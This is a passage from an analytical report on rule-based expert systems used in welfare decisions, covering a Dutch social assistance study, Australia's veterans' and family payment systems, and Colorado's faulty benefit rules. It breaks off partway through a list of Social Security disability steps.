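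Officers may also have skipped steps for reasons unrelated to software. According to a parliamentary paper from the 1999–2000 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, internal checks showed that staff in large municipalities often didn't follow the established procedures for social assistance, while staff in small ones did. If Groothuis's municipality was one of the lax ones, some of the errors she counted might have occurred without the software too.

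It's also possible that some officers considered the claimant's circumstances but didn't record this in the file. A study of files can't rule this out. Those officers would be less negligent, but the claimant would be little better off, because a decision is still defective if its stated reasons omit the circumstances.

MR-ABW decisions had about 0.8 errors each and IHS decisions about 0.1, but the two systems applied different statutes, so the gap doesn't show that full automation is more reliable than a program working with a human. The housing rules that IHS applied were closed, while the General Assistance Act needed judgement in places, including on sanctions. A program like IHS could not have made the sanctions decision unless the law was first changed to remove that judgement.

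The label "full support" is a little misleading here as well. Both systems produced letters with missing reasons. Groothuis counts this as an error under full support for IHS, where no officer saw the letter, and under partial support for MR-ABW, where an officer could have corrected it. The fault was much the same in both, and it came from whoever wrote the standard text. Counting the eleven MR-ABW letters under full support would give it 12 errors and leave partial support with five. So the figures don't establish that a task is safe once a system handles all of it. Of the 21 errors in the housing decisions, 19 came from tasks that IHS did alone.

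The eleven letters do show that the officers were poor at catching faults in the drafts. Groothuis doesn't say how many faulty drafts they corrected, but there were only 30 decisions. Even if every draft had been faulty and the officers had corrected the other 19, they would have missed more than a third of the faulty drafts. If fewer drafts were faulty, they missed a larger share. This part of her finding needs no comparison group, because it concerns only whether an officer's review removes the system's mistakes, and in this municipality it often didn't.

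The over-reliance explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Its best support comes from the sanction cases. In all five recorded errors, the officers completed the step the system prepared for them but omitted the weighing, which it didn't prepare. Groothuis doesn't say how many of the 30 decisions included a sanction. If only five did, the officers skipped the weighing every time, which would strengthen the explanation. A later section covers evidence on this question from other countries and from experiments.

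Groothuis proposes analysing complaints and case law, adjusting the system or the instructions where necessary, and training officers about the danger of relying on the system too much. Training seems the weakest of these, because an officer can know about the danger and still not notice the step missing from a particular draft. A more direct remedy would be to change the program, for example so that it does not print a sanction until the officer has entered something about each circumstance in article 14(2). Busy officers might well fill the boxes with stock phrases, but a supervisor could at least see the omission.

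### When the rules are right and the decision is wrong

As far as Groothuis could tell, the 46 errors arose in the letters, the data and the parts of the job that people did, and none came from a benefit rule that a programmer had translated wrongly. The builders of the British nationality and benefit programs had put most of their effort into getting such translations right. The Dutch program left article 14(2) to the officer, which was a gap in what it covered, but it didn't misapply the article.

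*The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration* (de Bruin, Prakken and Svensson, 2002) examines how far incorrect decisions can result from something other than a flaw in a program's rules or reasoning. Drawing on the literature, it identifies five possible causes, all involving the interaction between the program and its user. It then uses this list to look for risks in how a Dutch municipality processed income support claims with a knowledge-based system. This small case study was meant to illustrate how to use the list, so it doesn't show how common any of the causes is.

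In one of Groothuis's files, the parent of the young child lost money because an officer typed in a wrong answer. The program's rule about earnings was correct, and it would have passed any test because testers enter the right facts. Questions on a screen can also look simpler than they are, such as whether Joan has a partner living with her. An officer who doesn't know why the program needs the answer is more likely to get it wrong.

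Testing the program is therefore not enough for an agency. A supplier could run thousands of sample cases through MR-ABW and truthfully report that the rules worked, while a third of the letters went out with inadequate reasons. Finding those errors requires someone to compare real files with the law, which is slow work. In the time she had, Groothuis reviewed 30 files from the municipality and 200 from the ministry.

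The published work on MR-ABW also comes from a small circle of people. Groothuis and Svensson (2000) had reported the results of the MR-ABW study earlier, in *Expert system support and juridical quality*, and Svensson, a researcher at the University of Twente, also worked with de Bruin and Prakken. There's no sign that this biased the findings, which are unfavorable to the systems. But the Dutch evidence that partial support is dangerous rests mostly on one set of 30 files, and no independent team has repeated the count.

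### Tessec and the systems that came after it

In the 1980s, before MR-ABW, researchers developed an expert system for Dutch social assistance called Tessec. According to Svensson (2002) in *Information Polity*, several studies showed that it could improve decisions under the General Assistance Act, but municipalities didn't adopt it and its development stopped. By the start of the 21st century, a family of commercial products called the MR systems, which included MR-ABW, was in wide use. These systems performed the same tasks as Tessec, and Svensson describes them as very similar to it.

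Tessec had no customers despite favourable evaluations, whereas about a fifth of municipalities had bought MR systems before Groothuis published what she believed was the first study of such a system in daily use. Published evidence about how the MR systems performed in offices therefore can't have persuaded those municipalities to buy them.

Svensson thinks the difference lay in the municipalities, not the software. He argues that attitudes to the role of legislation changed during the 1990s in a way that made legal expert systems easier to accept. *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making* (Svensson, 2002), a book chapter from the same year, lists three factors that promoted the systems in social assistance: the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials, and closer scrutiny of their offices.

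This may be because offices differ in how they use the statute. Staff who treat it as a framework for their professional judgement about a client would see a program that goes through it rule by rule as an insult, or at least a nuisance. In an office where inspectors check files against national rules and the manager has to answer for deviations, staff would see the same program as protection, because it applies the same rules to everyone and produces a document for the file.

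If that is roughly what happened, it may also help explain the errors. An office that buys a system mainly to satisfy inspectors needs only files that look complete. A draft sanction that omits the claimant's circumstances looks complete to anyone who isn't checking for them. This is speculation, because Groothuis doesn't report why her municipality chose MR-ABW.

The MR systems may also have succeeded for more ordinary reasons. MR-ABW ran on personal computers and office networks and sent its drafts straight to a word processor. Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, describe widespread disappointment with the Dutch legal expert systems of the late 1980s and 1990s. Keeping the systems up to date was complex and took a lot of resources, and they worked best where the rules and inputs were relatively simple. Offices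 still kept most legal information on paper. Timmer and Rietveld interviewed 15 lawyers, academics and others with experience of such systems, and found that failure to analyze users' needs well enough was still a main reason the systems failed. A system much like Tessec could have succeeded ten years later simply because it fitted better into an office that already worked on computers. Svensson's explanation and this one could both be true, and the history of two products isn't enough to test one against the other.

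Some contemporary observers didn't notice the change. Besseling and colleagues wrote in August 2000 that Dutch social policy was only taking its first cautious steps with expert systems, and gave a system for unemployment benefit as their example. That seems inconsistent with one product's use in a fifth of municipalities, but they had found their cases mainly through internet search engines and suspected that public information lagged behind reality. They expected expert systems to make the award of benefits faster and more transparent. The decisions that Groothuis was examining at about that time show that the hope for transparency was too optimistic, because readers couldn't follow the calculations in them even though the program could trace every step.

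Legal scholars and social scientists had objected to using expert systems in this field. Svensson accepts that their objections clearly have some validity, but notes that they did not stop municipalities from introducing the systems.

Dutch municipalities still use programs of this type. Rijswijk has used one since 2004, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's January 2026 entry, *Process Knowledge Support*. An officer enters the applicant's details, the program checks them against stored rules and proposes an outcome, and the officer decides whether to accept it. The program then drafts the report or decision. The same input always gives the same result, and people change the rules by hand when the law or policy changes. About 80 municipalities use a system for benefit applications, according to another entry in the register from September 2025. It's unclear whether either program descends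 from the MR systems.

Rijswijk considers the effect on citizens limited because a professional always makes the final decision. The same was true in the municipality Groothuis studied, where an officer was responsible for all 30 decisions and could have changed any of the drafts. Rijswijk lists training, spot checks and audits among its precautions, and tells staff to treat the system as a tool, not as a substitute for their own assessment. These measures are sensible and close to what Groothuis recommended. However, the entry gives no results from the checks, such as how often officers depart from the program's advice or how many decisions contain errors.

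## Australia: veterans' compensation and family payments under the same supplier

SoftLaw, Dayal and Johnson's employer, built two large expert systems for the Australian government. The Department of Veterans' Affairs commissioned one in 1992 to process compensation claims, and hundreds of officers came to use it. Work on the other, for family payments, began in 2000 and ended less than four years later, after two agencies had spent about $64.4 million (all amounts are in Australian dollars). Both ran on SoftLaw's STATUTE software, so the supplier or product can't easily explain why their outcomes differed so much.

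### Veterans' claims and the medical rules

Australia pays pensions to veterans disabled by their service and to the dependants of veterans who died because of it. Burgess, Cremen and colleagues (1994), in *CCPS*, describe how the department handled these claims before SoftLaw, their employer, built the Compensation Claims Processing System. A claim passed through at least nine stages, each handled by a different officer, and nobody was responsible for the whole claim. The department aimed to decide claims within 180 days but took longer on most of them. Its six offices accepted between 55% and 68% of disability claims, and local differences among veterans couldn't explain the gap. Veterans appealed more than 30% of decisions, and about 40% of those appeals changed the result. Veterans' groups openly advised claimants to hold information back for the appeal.

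To build the system, the department first had to write down its medical policy. It produced a Statement of Principles for each of the 130 most commonly claimed conditions, listing the ways service could have caused it. For hepatitis B, one way was an organ transplant. The program asked whether the veteran had received a transplant before the hepatitis began, what illness the transplant treated, whether service had caused that illness, and whether the organ had been adequately screened.

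The question about the earlier illness could require a second investigation. For example, pancreatitis counted as service-related if gallstones caused it and service caused the gallstones. Gallstones, in turn, counted if cirrhosis of the liver caused them and service caused the cirrhosis. To reject the pancreatitis claim, an officer had to rule out the whole chain, and for some conditions this could in theory mean investigating more than seven others.

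Before CCPS was ready, the department issued the statements as documents and asked officers to follow them by hand. This was apparently too much to do on paper, and the differences between offices grew. Burgess and colleagues give no figures for this, but it suggests that clearer rules alone didn't make decisions consistent.

### What the officer still decided

With CCPS, one officer could take a claim from registration to the final letter. The officer checked that the person was entitled to claim and entered the diagnosis. The program found the relevant statement, identified which chains of causes applied and used a short series of questions to eliminate some of them. It prepared questionnaires about the rest for the veteran or the veteran's doctor. Once the answers arrived, the officer tested the possible causes against the rules. The program wrote the decision letter, with reasons and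 appeal rights, and the department's mainframe paid any pension.

The officer could accept a claim as soon as one cause fitted the facts. But CCPS blocked a rejection until the officer had dealt with every cause on the list, because the law required the department to investigate all possible grounds, including ones the veteran hadn't raised. The Dutch social assistance system had no such block, and its officers imposed sanctions without weighing the circumstances. An officer using CCPS could still mark a cause as not worth pursuing without much thought, and there seems to be no published count of how often that happened.

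The officers mostly judged facts, such as whether a particular veteran's illness came from service. They did this with less medical help than before, because the department stopped consulting its own doctors in more than 90% of claims. The department also wanted lower-grade staff to make the decisions.

CCPS may also have departed slightly from the law. Under the hepatitis B statement, the listed grounds would "generally" support a claim, which left room for exceptions, but the rules SoftLaw published for the transplant ground have no equivalent. The law soon became more like the program. In 1994 the government set up the Repatriation Medical Authority, an independent panel of five medical experts, to issue new statements. These specify factors that must exist before service can count as the cause, and they bind officers, the review board and the appeals tribunal. Fixed rules therefore largely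 settled the general medical question, while officers still decided the facts of each case.

### How much of the gain is confirmed

The best-known figures for CCPS come from its supplier. In 1994 Burgess and colleagues expected staff savings of more than $3 million a year and reported that the target time for a claim had fallen from 180 days to 28. These were forecasts and targets, because some offices had not yet started using the system. In *Highway to Government Pay*, a later, undated promotional article, Appleyard quotes SoftLaw's chief executive as saying that processing time fell from 150 days to 60, productivity rose by 90% and the department saved $2 million a year.

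The department's own estimates were similar. The Australian National Audit Office reproduced them in a 2000–01 report on veterans' appeals. The average time for claims and appeals fell from 160 days to around 60, and running costs fell by $2–3 million a year. About 30% fewer staff finalised almost 30% more decisions, which the department described as a productivity gain of around 80%.

An earlier audit, in 1996–97, tentatively estimated from workload and staffing data that the department was saving $3 million a year, but the auditors lacked the data on offsetting costs to be sure. A departmental evaluation in 1997 also found clear savings but advised caution about their size. CCPS was delivered about a year late and cost over $7 million to develop, roughly double the earlier estimates. But savings of $2–3 million a year would have covered the development cost within about four years, so it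 was probably a good investment.

The auditors also found that decisions had become substantially more consistent, with some acceptance rates converging between states. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the program, because the binding medical statements were introduced at about the same time. But the attempt to apply the earlier statements by hand had failed, which is a reason to give the program some of the credit.

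The results for appeals were more disappointing. SoftLaw had reported expectations that appeals would fall dramatically, which would lower costs. The average cost of a first decision did fall, from $993 in 1991–92 to about $530 in 1999–2000, but total spending on reviews rose by more than 10% in real terms. The department kept some disputes away from the review board by resolving more of them through cheaper internal reviews. Veterans still had a good chance of winning an appeal, often with new evidence. In 2000–01, the auditors mainly recommended that the department keep improving its investigations and its reasons at the first stage, two of the things CCPS was meant to fix.

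It isn't clear how long CCPS remained central to the department's work. *Veterans' Compensation Advices*, an undated page in the Department of Veterans' Affairs' policy library, still describes it as generating decision letters and investigation documents. By 2016–17 the department also had a newer system meant to manage the flow of claims. The Australian National Audit Office found that staff used it mainly to store records, tracked their work in personal spreadsheets and sometimes lost claims in handovers between teams. The auditors singled out the department's practice of splitting up and reassembling claims under two other compensation laws. Claims under the Act that CCPS served still went through a single process from start to finish. That may be a legacy of CCPS, though the auditors don't make the connection. The department has since begun trials of language models, which a later section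 covers.

### Edge and the system it had to work with

The family payments system, Edge, was a joint project of the Department of Family and Community Services, which made the policy, and Centrelink, which paid the money. New family payments were due to start in July 2000, and officials estimated that more than 8,000 legal, policy and business rules governed them. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Edge Project* (2005), SoftLaw received around $30 million of the project's $64.4 million, and up to 150 people from the three organisations worked on the system.

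Centrelink already had a set of mainframe programs, known as ISIS, that recorded claims and processed payments under the same law. Officers were to interview families using Edge, which would choose the questions, work out the entitlement and send the results to ISIS. SoftLaw finished a standalone version in April 2001, close to schedule. The version that connected to the mainframe took much longer.

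Centrelink explained that Edge stored answers that followed the legislation, such as a yes or no for a particular subsection, while ISIS stored three-character codes that staff typed into its screens. Someone had to work out which codes matched which legal answers. ISIS also needed facts that are not in the legislation, such as bank account details. The programs that carried data between the two systems were still under development, and Edge had to change each time they did.

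Bench-Capon's advice to mirror the statute was probably sound, but the British nationality program didn't have to exchange data with other systems. A program that mirrors the statute can be harder to connect to an office's existing computers if they organise information differently.

By July 2002 the agencies considered Edge ready enough to use in four Centrelink offices. Officers there handled 545 claims in four weeks and completed 207 (38%) entirely in Edge. They sent 215 straight to the mainframe because Edge couldn't yet deal with that kind of case. Another 58 needed extra work on the mainframe, 47 were waiting for information, and 18 hit fatal errors partway through.

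| Period | Setting | Claims | Completed in Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2002 | First four offices | 545 | 38% |
| February–March 2003 | Two offices told to try Edge first | 363 | 48.5% |
| July 2003 | Usability laboratory | 72 | 68.1% |
| September 2003 | Usability exercise, fairly simple claims | – | 88.6% |

The trend was upwards, but the project team's predictions were much higher than the results. A report in February 2003 put the share of claims within Edge's scope at about 93%, but in the trial that began later that month the figure was 48.5%. The September figure includes claims that needed two or three attempts, which officers with a queue of work were unlikely to make.

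### Why officers went back to the mainframe

Edge reached 28 of about 320 offices before the agencies suspended the roll-out in February 2003. That month the project surveyed 17 staff in four of the offices. Most found Edge easy to use, but seven had stopped using it. A basic claim took 5–10 minutes on the mainframe and over 20 minutes in Edge. When officers started a claim, they also knew the mainframe could finish it but couldn't be sure that Edge could.

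Edge was slow, and Centrelink's performance target was to pay 85% of family benefit claims within 21 days, so an officer who used Edge conscientiously risked looking less productive. The policy department told the auditors that it would happily have accepted slower processing in return for fewer errors, but the auditors found no evidence that it had told the officers or Centrelink.

The design also assumed that officers would interview families in person, but most families applied by post or phone. Officers copying answers from a paper form wanted the questions in the form's order, so the team built fixed sequences to match it. This removed much of the benefit of having a program choose the questions and left officers with no easy way to follow up a blank or contradictory answer. Only one of the staff surveyed had used Edge for an interactive interview.

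This may have the same cause as its apparent opposite in the Dutch municipality, where officers accepted drafts they should have corrected. Busy officers tend to take the quickest route to a finished file, and the Dutch program provided that route while Edge slowed them down.

### The accuracy advantage that disappeared

The main argument for continuing with Edge was accuracy. In late 2001 Centrelink checked 617 claims that officers had processed on the mainframe. It reported errors in 430 of them (70%) and judged that Edge would have prevented errors in 319, just over half of the claims checked.

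Most of the errors, such as missing paperwork and untranscribed contact details, had no confirmed effect on payments. The checkers identified 16 wrong payments and thought another 37 likely, together less than 9% of the claims, but they warned that blank answers on forms could hide more. The estimate also assumed a finished version of Edge, although the actual system couldn't process around half of claims. Some of the checkers worked on the Edge project, and the auditors thought the exercise may have been biased in its favour.

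In March 2003 a unit outside the project ran another comparison. Staff put at least 200 new claims already processed on the mainframe through Edge. They checked the results against some of Centrelink's standards, including whether the right person was getting the right payment, at the right rate and from the right date. They found no significant difference between the two systems.

Much of the change probably came from measuring something different, since most of the 2001 errors weren't clearly payment errors. The work on the mainframe may also have become more accurate. Centrelink had been running a campaign against errors, and from July 2002 its random checks found more than 95% of payments correct in every quarter. Meanwhile, the Edge team was planning to cut questions to speed up the program, which would have made its information less complete. It's unclear whether the team made any of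 those cuts before the comparison.

Two hundred claims is also a small sample. If 5% of payments were wrong, there were only about ten errors for Edge to prevent, so the check could easily have missed a modest improvement. After the 2003 result, there was no longer evidence that Edge had a large advantage, but it may still have been better.

By then it was also clear that Edge could do little about the biggest payment problem. Families had to estimate their income for the year ahead, and Centrelink corrected the payments once it knew their actual income. Officials had assumed that 5% of families would be overpaid. In June 2002 they learned that more than a third had been overpaid in the first year.

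Edge did prove useful as a check on the mainframe. The project listed 17 places where ISIS might not be following the law or policy, including cases where it assumed a 364-day year. Centrelink replied that 13 of these didn't affect entitlements, already had a manual fix or matched what the policy department had approved. It had corrected the other four.

### Two accounts of maintenance

Dayal, by then SoftLaw's chief executive, told a parliamentary hearing in August 2005 that the main difficulty had been connecting the rule base to a mainframe that had accumulated its own rules over 15 years. His evidence is recorded in the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Review of Auditor-General’s reports tabled between 18 January and 18 April 2005* (2005). He said SoftLaw had built the rule base quickly and maintained it "quite successfully over the project". By the end, he said, about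 74% of cases could go right through to the mainframe.

The agencies' own review in November 2003 concluded instead that running Edge alongside ISIS created "an unsustainable workload of dual development and maintenance". The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit included both statements in its report and added that the rate of legislative change had made the workload worse, but it didn't say which account it believed.

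Dayal had an interest in defending his product and had been in London for much of the later part of the project, but the contract records partly support him. The number of items SoftLaw had to deliver rose only from 24 to 27 for the rule base, despite some 70 changes to the legislation, but from 13 to 66 for the connection to the mainframe. An evaluation of the first connected pilot found no legal or policy errors in Edge, although the pilot covered just 84 fairly simple claims. Nobody seems to have independently checked the full rule base against the law.

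Other evidence suggests that maintenance was harder than Dayal implied. In 2002 the government let families who had been overpaid choose a lower rate for the rest of the year. The change needed no new legislation, but it meant continually adjusting the Edge rule base, which the designers hadn't planned for. According to the project's minutes, this work left too little time to develop and test the next release. SoftLaw had also delivered a $650,000 tool for policy officials to try out possible amendments, but they were unlikely ever to use it directly, partly because the rule base was too complex for them to manipulate. By contrast, SoftLaw had said in 1994 that the department's own experts could easily display and update the veterans' rules.

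The two accounts are compatible if SoftLaw was describing only the rule base and the review covered everything the agencies had to keep running. Keeping the rule base current would not have removed the rest of the work. When the law changed, programmers had to change both ISIS and Edge and make sure the two still exchanged the right data. ISIS was also changing as Centrelink learned how the new payments worked, and Edge had to be changed to match.

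The auditors thought the review was stating the obvious, because one of the systems would eventually have to be shut down. Centrelink couldn't switch off ISIS until Edge could handle every family payment, and nobody knew when that would be. An agency can tolerate maintaining two systems for a year or two while it moves to a better one. Without a believable end date, the double maintenance becomes permanent, and that seems to be the strongest reason for stopping work on Edge. The agencies stopped in November 2003, a month before the contract was due to finish.

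### What the two systems can be used to argue

The Australian National Audit Office wrote in its audit summary that one reason for the failure was Centrelink's difficulty in integrating Edge, and that this was not due to "any inherent defects in expert systems". CCPS supports that view, since a similar program from the same company worked well enough for hundreds of officers. But Centrelink told the auditors that the mismatch between legal answers and mainframe codes was peculiar to expert systems and outside systems whose builders didn't control the data. On that account, the integration problem came partly from building a program around the law.

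CCPS exchanged data with a mainframe too, so the need for a link can't by itself have made Edge fail. The outcomes probably differed because of what each mainframe already did. In the veterans' department it stored records and paid pensions, and CCPS replaced a slow manual process in which people decided whether service had caused an illness. Edge had to do a job that ISIS already did under the same rules, and officers could switch back to ISIS whenever they liked.

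CCPS doesn't seem to have had the advantage of stable law. Burgess and colleagues called the medical policy "extremely volatile", because legislation, case law and medical evidence could all change it. The statements may have been easier to update because each one dealt with a single condition, but this is a guess, since no one has published a count of changes to CCPS to compare with the 70 for Edge.

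Edge was clearly governed worse than the veterans' system. One department owned the veterans' policy, staff and budget, while the two agencies behind Edge never signed an agreement on how to share its costs and savings. Their joint steering committee didn't meet in full after November 2001, and members who didn't reply to its papers were counted as approving them. Centrelink also had little reason to hurry, since finishing could have meant handing over savings of more than $11 million a year. Its chief information officer told the parliamentary hearing that nobody above the project manager had the technical knowledge to question his optimism. The parliamentary committee found it unacceptable that no one would take responsibility.

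Better governance would probably have exposed the problems sooner and saved money. It is much less certain that it would have saved Edge, because a well-run steering committee would still have faced the same mainframe and the same families who had to guess their incomes. CCPS had a single owner and still ran a year late at double the estimated cost. There are only two systems to compare, and they differed in their law, mainframes and management, so nobody can say how much each of these mattered.

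### The entitlement calculation engine

Centrelink later tried again with a different supplier, Infosys. The company built an entitlement calculation engine, a program to determine who was eligible for welfare and how much to pay them. According to iTnews' *Centrelink's scrapped $191m ECE had processed just 784 claims* (2023), the government had set aside $299.8 million for the engine and had spent $191 million when it wrote the project off in July 2023.

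The 784 claims were for the age pension, and the engine processed them only in "shadow" mode, while the existing system ran the same calculations. This was a safer test than the Edge roll-out, because officers didn't lose time and claimants didn't depend on the result. But after $191 million, the engine had not replaced the existing calculation for a single claim. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, had started a review of the design in late 2022. Without a published account of its findings, it's unclear whether the engine failed for the same reasons as Edge or for new ones.

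## The United States: wrong rules in Colorado and decision tools at Social Security

Edge seems to have stated the law fairly well, but it never came into general use. Colorado, by contrast, moved its main welfare programmes onto the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) on 1 September 2004, and the system applied rules that differed from federal or state law. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, counted more than 900 such rules between the launch and April 2007.

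CBMS worked out who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash assistance, and how much they should get. It had the same basic design as an expert system, with the rules kept separate from the program that applied them. A contractor, EDS, built the program, and programmers employed by the state wrote the rules in what they called decision tables.

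### How the rules went wrong

The state had plenty of warning. *Colorado Benefits Management System (B)* (Fukami and McCubbrey, 2006) reports that it signed a $220 million fixed-price contract before settling what the system had to do. A firm hired to monitor the project reported many defects in the decision tables and doubted that the state could manage them. The state let the firm's contract end in January 2004, citing lack of funds. In August, four county directors whose staff would have to use CBMS wrote that a September launch was "unacceptable". The two officials in charge replied that the only alternative was to cancel the project.

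Colorado had piloted CBMS for 20 days in a few counties. According to Citron, EDS never tested whether the rules matched policy. Deloitte reviewed the system in 2005 and found 175 defects in the Medicaid tables alone. It attributed the wrong rules partly to programmers misinterpreting policy.

Citron illustrates how that could happen with a federal rule that limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule had six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The table shows some of the errors Citron found in CBMS.

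| What CBMS did | What the law said | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility" | Federal law set no such condition | February 2005 |
| Ignored phone bills when calculating food stamps | Phone bills counted as a household expense | April 2005 |
| Gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours | Students generally had to work 20 hours a week | July 2005 |
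| Refused food stamps to people with drug convictions | Colorado allowed them unless the court had found misuse of food stamps | February 2007 |
| Applied income and asset limits to women with breast or cervical cancer | Neither federal nor state law authorised these limits for their Medicaid | March 2007 |

The student rule was too generous, so the error doesn't look like a hidden attempt to cut benefits. Calo and Citron wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that programmers had put wrong rules into benefit systems more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose.

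Citron obtained the notes that programmers issued with each round of corrections through a public records request and took her count from them, so it covers only the errors that someone noticed. She doesn't give the total number of rules, so it's unclear what share were wrong. A wrong rule could also affect thousands of people or almost nobody.

Her estimate that CBMS made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions is also rough. It seems to rest on a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month, which would come to about 340,000 by April 2007 if every month had been that bad. The state auditor provided firmer evidence, finding at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases sampled. The official error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Some of these errors will have come from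 typing mistakes or missing documents, so the figures don't only count errors caused by wrong rules.

### Who found the errors, and who paid for them

Claimants, county workers, journalists and lawyers exposed many of the problems after the launch, but getting a rule changed this way was slow. In May 2005 a Denver newspaper reported on the treatment of cancer patients, and the correction came nearly two years later. County workers could report a fault to a help desk, but preparing a report took up to two hours, and the help desk staff refused reports about problems they already knew of. Many workers stopped reporting faults.

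CBMS also lacked the trace that early expert systems offered when a user typed "how". It could reject a claim with just the words "Eligibility Denied", and it kept no record of which facts and rules had led to a decision, so a worker who suspected that a rule was wrong had no easy way to check.

Instead, workers learned to work around the system. By July 2006, the official instructions for doing so ran to 5,943 pages, and Citron reports that some workers entered fictitious data to avoid errors. This may have got people the right benefits, but it also left false information in their files.

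Citron takes Colorado as evidence of over-reliance because county workers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but that seems only partly right. Many of these workers complained, their directors had opposed the launch, and in 2008 a group of state workers marched on the capitol over the lack of progress. Fukami and McCubbrey write that the arrangements required CBMS, not the counties, to make the decisions. Many workers probably knew that an answer was wrong but couldn't change it.

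Lawyers working with the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an antipoverty group, sued the state in 2004. Their complaint describes Roxanne Martinez, a mother of two, who received about 71 notices about her family's Medicaid between February and November 2005, many of them contradictory. A debt collector pursued her for the cost of care in a month when the state had told her she was covered. Another claimant, who was disabled, received about 143 notices in eight months.

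In December 2004 a judge ordered the state to open an emergency call centre and set a tight schedule for 30,000 overdue applications. The backlog fell sharply, but the delays later returned. Fukami and McCubbrey (2011), in *Colorado Benefits Management System (C)*, report that the lawyers were back in court more than six years after the launch. They also describe a nine-year-old boy who died of asthma in 2009 after a benefits error cut off his prescriptions. The county's records showed that he qualified for Medicaid, but pharmacists couldn't find him in the system. That points to a failure to pass on data, with no sign of a wrong eligibility rule.

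The errors also cost the state money. The federal government demanded about $10.9 million for overpaid food stamps. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), the state repaid $9.4 million in 2008.

### Did the programmers make law?

Citron's main argument is that Colorado's programmers made new policy without the public procedure that the law requires. Under American administrative law, an agency that wants to stop one person's Medicaid must give that person notice and a chance to be heard. If it wants to change the rules for everyone, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final choice, instead of holding thousands of separate hearings.

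Neither protection worked against a wrong rule in CBMS. The rule applied to everyone in a category, as a new regulation would, but nobody had published it or asked for comments. A claimant could still ask for a hearing about her own case, but neither she nor the hearing officer could see the rule the system had applied.

Citron illustrates this with a woman of sixty who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, even during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home, and this could increase her food stamps. If CBMS classifies her as not homeless, the worker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives. The woman can't tell which, so she doesn't know whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

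Citron argues that a programming mistake can amount to a policy, because courts look at what an agency does as well as what it intends. In one case, a federal appeals court found that an agency had in effect adopted a binding rule because it had followed a supposedly flexible policy in about 292 of 300 cases. CBMS applied its rules far more rigidly than that agency did.

This describes the effect on claimants well enough, but it doesn't fit the clearest errors very well. Colorado's income limit on cancer patients was unlawful, and even months of public comment couldn't have made it lawful. The state only needed to remove it. Citron accepts that agencies can correct such mistakes without a full rule-making procedure.

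Citron's argument is stronger where the law leaves a gap that someone has to fill. CBMS required workers to say whether a homeless applicant for food stamps was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy called for the question. She couldn't establish whether a programmer or a policy official had thought of it. The British researchers who coded Supplementary Benefit had met a similar gap, over capital paid in instalments, but they described the problem in a published paper, while the public in Colorado had no such account.

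Citron also explains why ordinary hearings are unlikely to uncover faulty code. Courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against what it would achieve. Paying an expert $20,000 to examine the program looks absurd in a dispute over $2,000 of benefits. But if the expert finds a wrong rule, correcting it also protects everyone else it would have affected, at almost no extra cost. Citron argues that courts should count this wider protection. That seems right, and it applies to any program used to decide many cases in the same way.

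Her remedies include publishing the code, keeping a record of how the program reached each decision, and testing the rules against cases written by independent policy experts. The tests seem the most practical, because an expert can write down what a pregnant applicant should get without reading any code, and an agency can rerun the same cases whenever a programmer changes the program. The tests would miss errors in situations that nobody thought to include, so they would work best if the agency added a case each time a claimant or worker found a mistake.

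### Tennessee and the automatic renewals

Other states had similar problems at the time. Citron cites a 2007 audit in which the Texas system got four of six food stamp test cases wrong, and reports that California's system denied Medicaid to foster children. More recent cases suggest the problems have continued.

Tennessee's Medicaid programme introduced a new eligibility system, built by Deloitte, in 2019. In August 2024, more than four years into a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully denied or ended coverage for thousands of people. The system had failed to load relevant data, placed people in the wrong households and missed categories under which they might have qualified. As in Colorado, people legally entitled to coverage could need a lawsuit to get it.

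In 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, identified a simpler error that affected many more states. States must try to renew people's coverage automatically from data they already hold before sending out a form. They are supposed to check each person separately, because children can usually qualify at a higher family income than their parents. Many systems tested the whole household instead. If the data confirmed that a child qualified but not that the mother did, the system sent the family a form. If nobody returned it, the child could lose coverage too.

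By September 2023, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported this problem, and the agency expected nearly half a million people, many of them children, to get their coverage back. A pandemic measure had stopped states from ending most people's coverage between 2020 and March 2023, which probably helped hide the mistake.

Programmers in 30 places probably didn't misread the rule independently. More likely, state agencies and the few companies that build these systems had settled on the same convenient interpretation, or failed to question it. If so, checking the code more closely against each state's specification wouldn't have helped, because the specification would have been wrong too. Someone had to compare the results with federal law. The errors affecting Australian job seekers had a different cause, because that system was correct until the law changed and the system didn't.

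Colorado still uses CBMS. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) listed outdated financial information and wrong reply deadlines among the system's later errors. The same group's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) calculates from contract documents that the state spent at least $315 million on Deloitte's work on the system from 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2025. The group was behind the 2004 lawsuit and is hardly neutral, but the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality also describes a cumbersome system in which one moderately complex application could take a worker through 80 screens. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that some understaffed states are now trying newer forms of AI for benefits work, and that one claims its system taught itself all the state's eligibility rules.

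### Guided decisions at Social Security

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the federal disability programme, instead used rule-based tools to guide officials through decisions they still had to make themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the SSA's experience.

Adults claiming disability benefits go through five steps:

1. If the claimant is doing substantial paid work, the SSA refuses the claim.
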